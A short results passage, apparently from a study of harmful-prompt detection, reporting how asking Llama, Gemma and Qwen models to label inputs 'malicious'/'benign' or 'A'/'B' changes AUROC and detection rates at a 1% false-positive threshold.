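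Instructing the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Those words weren't needed for the improvement, since the meaningless labels "A" and "B" produced similar gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points.

The labels mattered more when the threshold allowed only 1% of harmless prompts to be flagged. For Llama, the meaningful labels raised the share of harmful prompts detected at that threshold by 19.6 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points.
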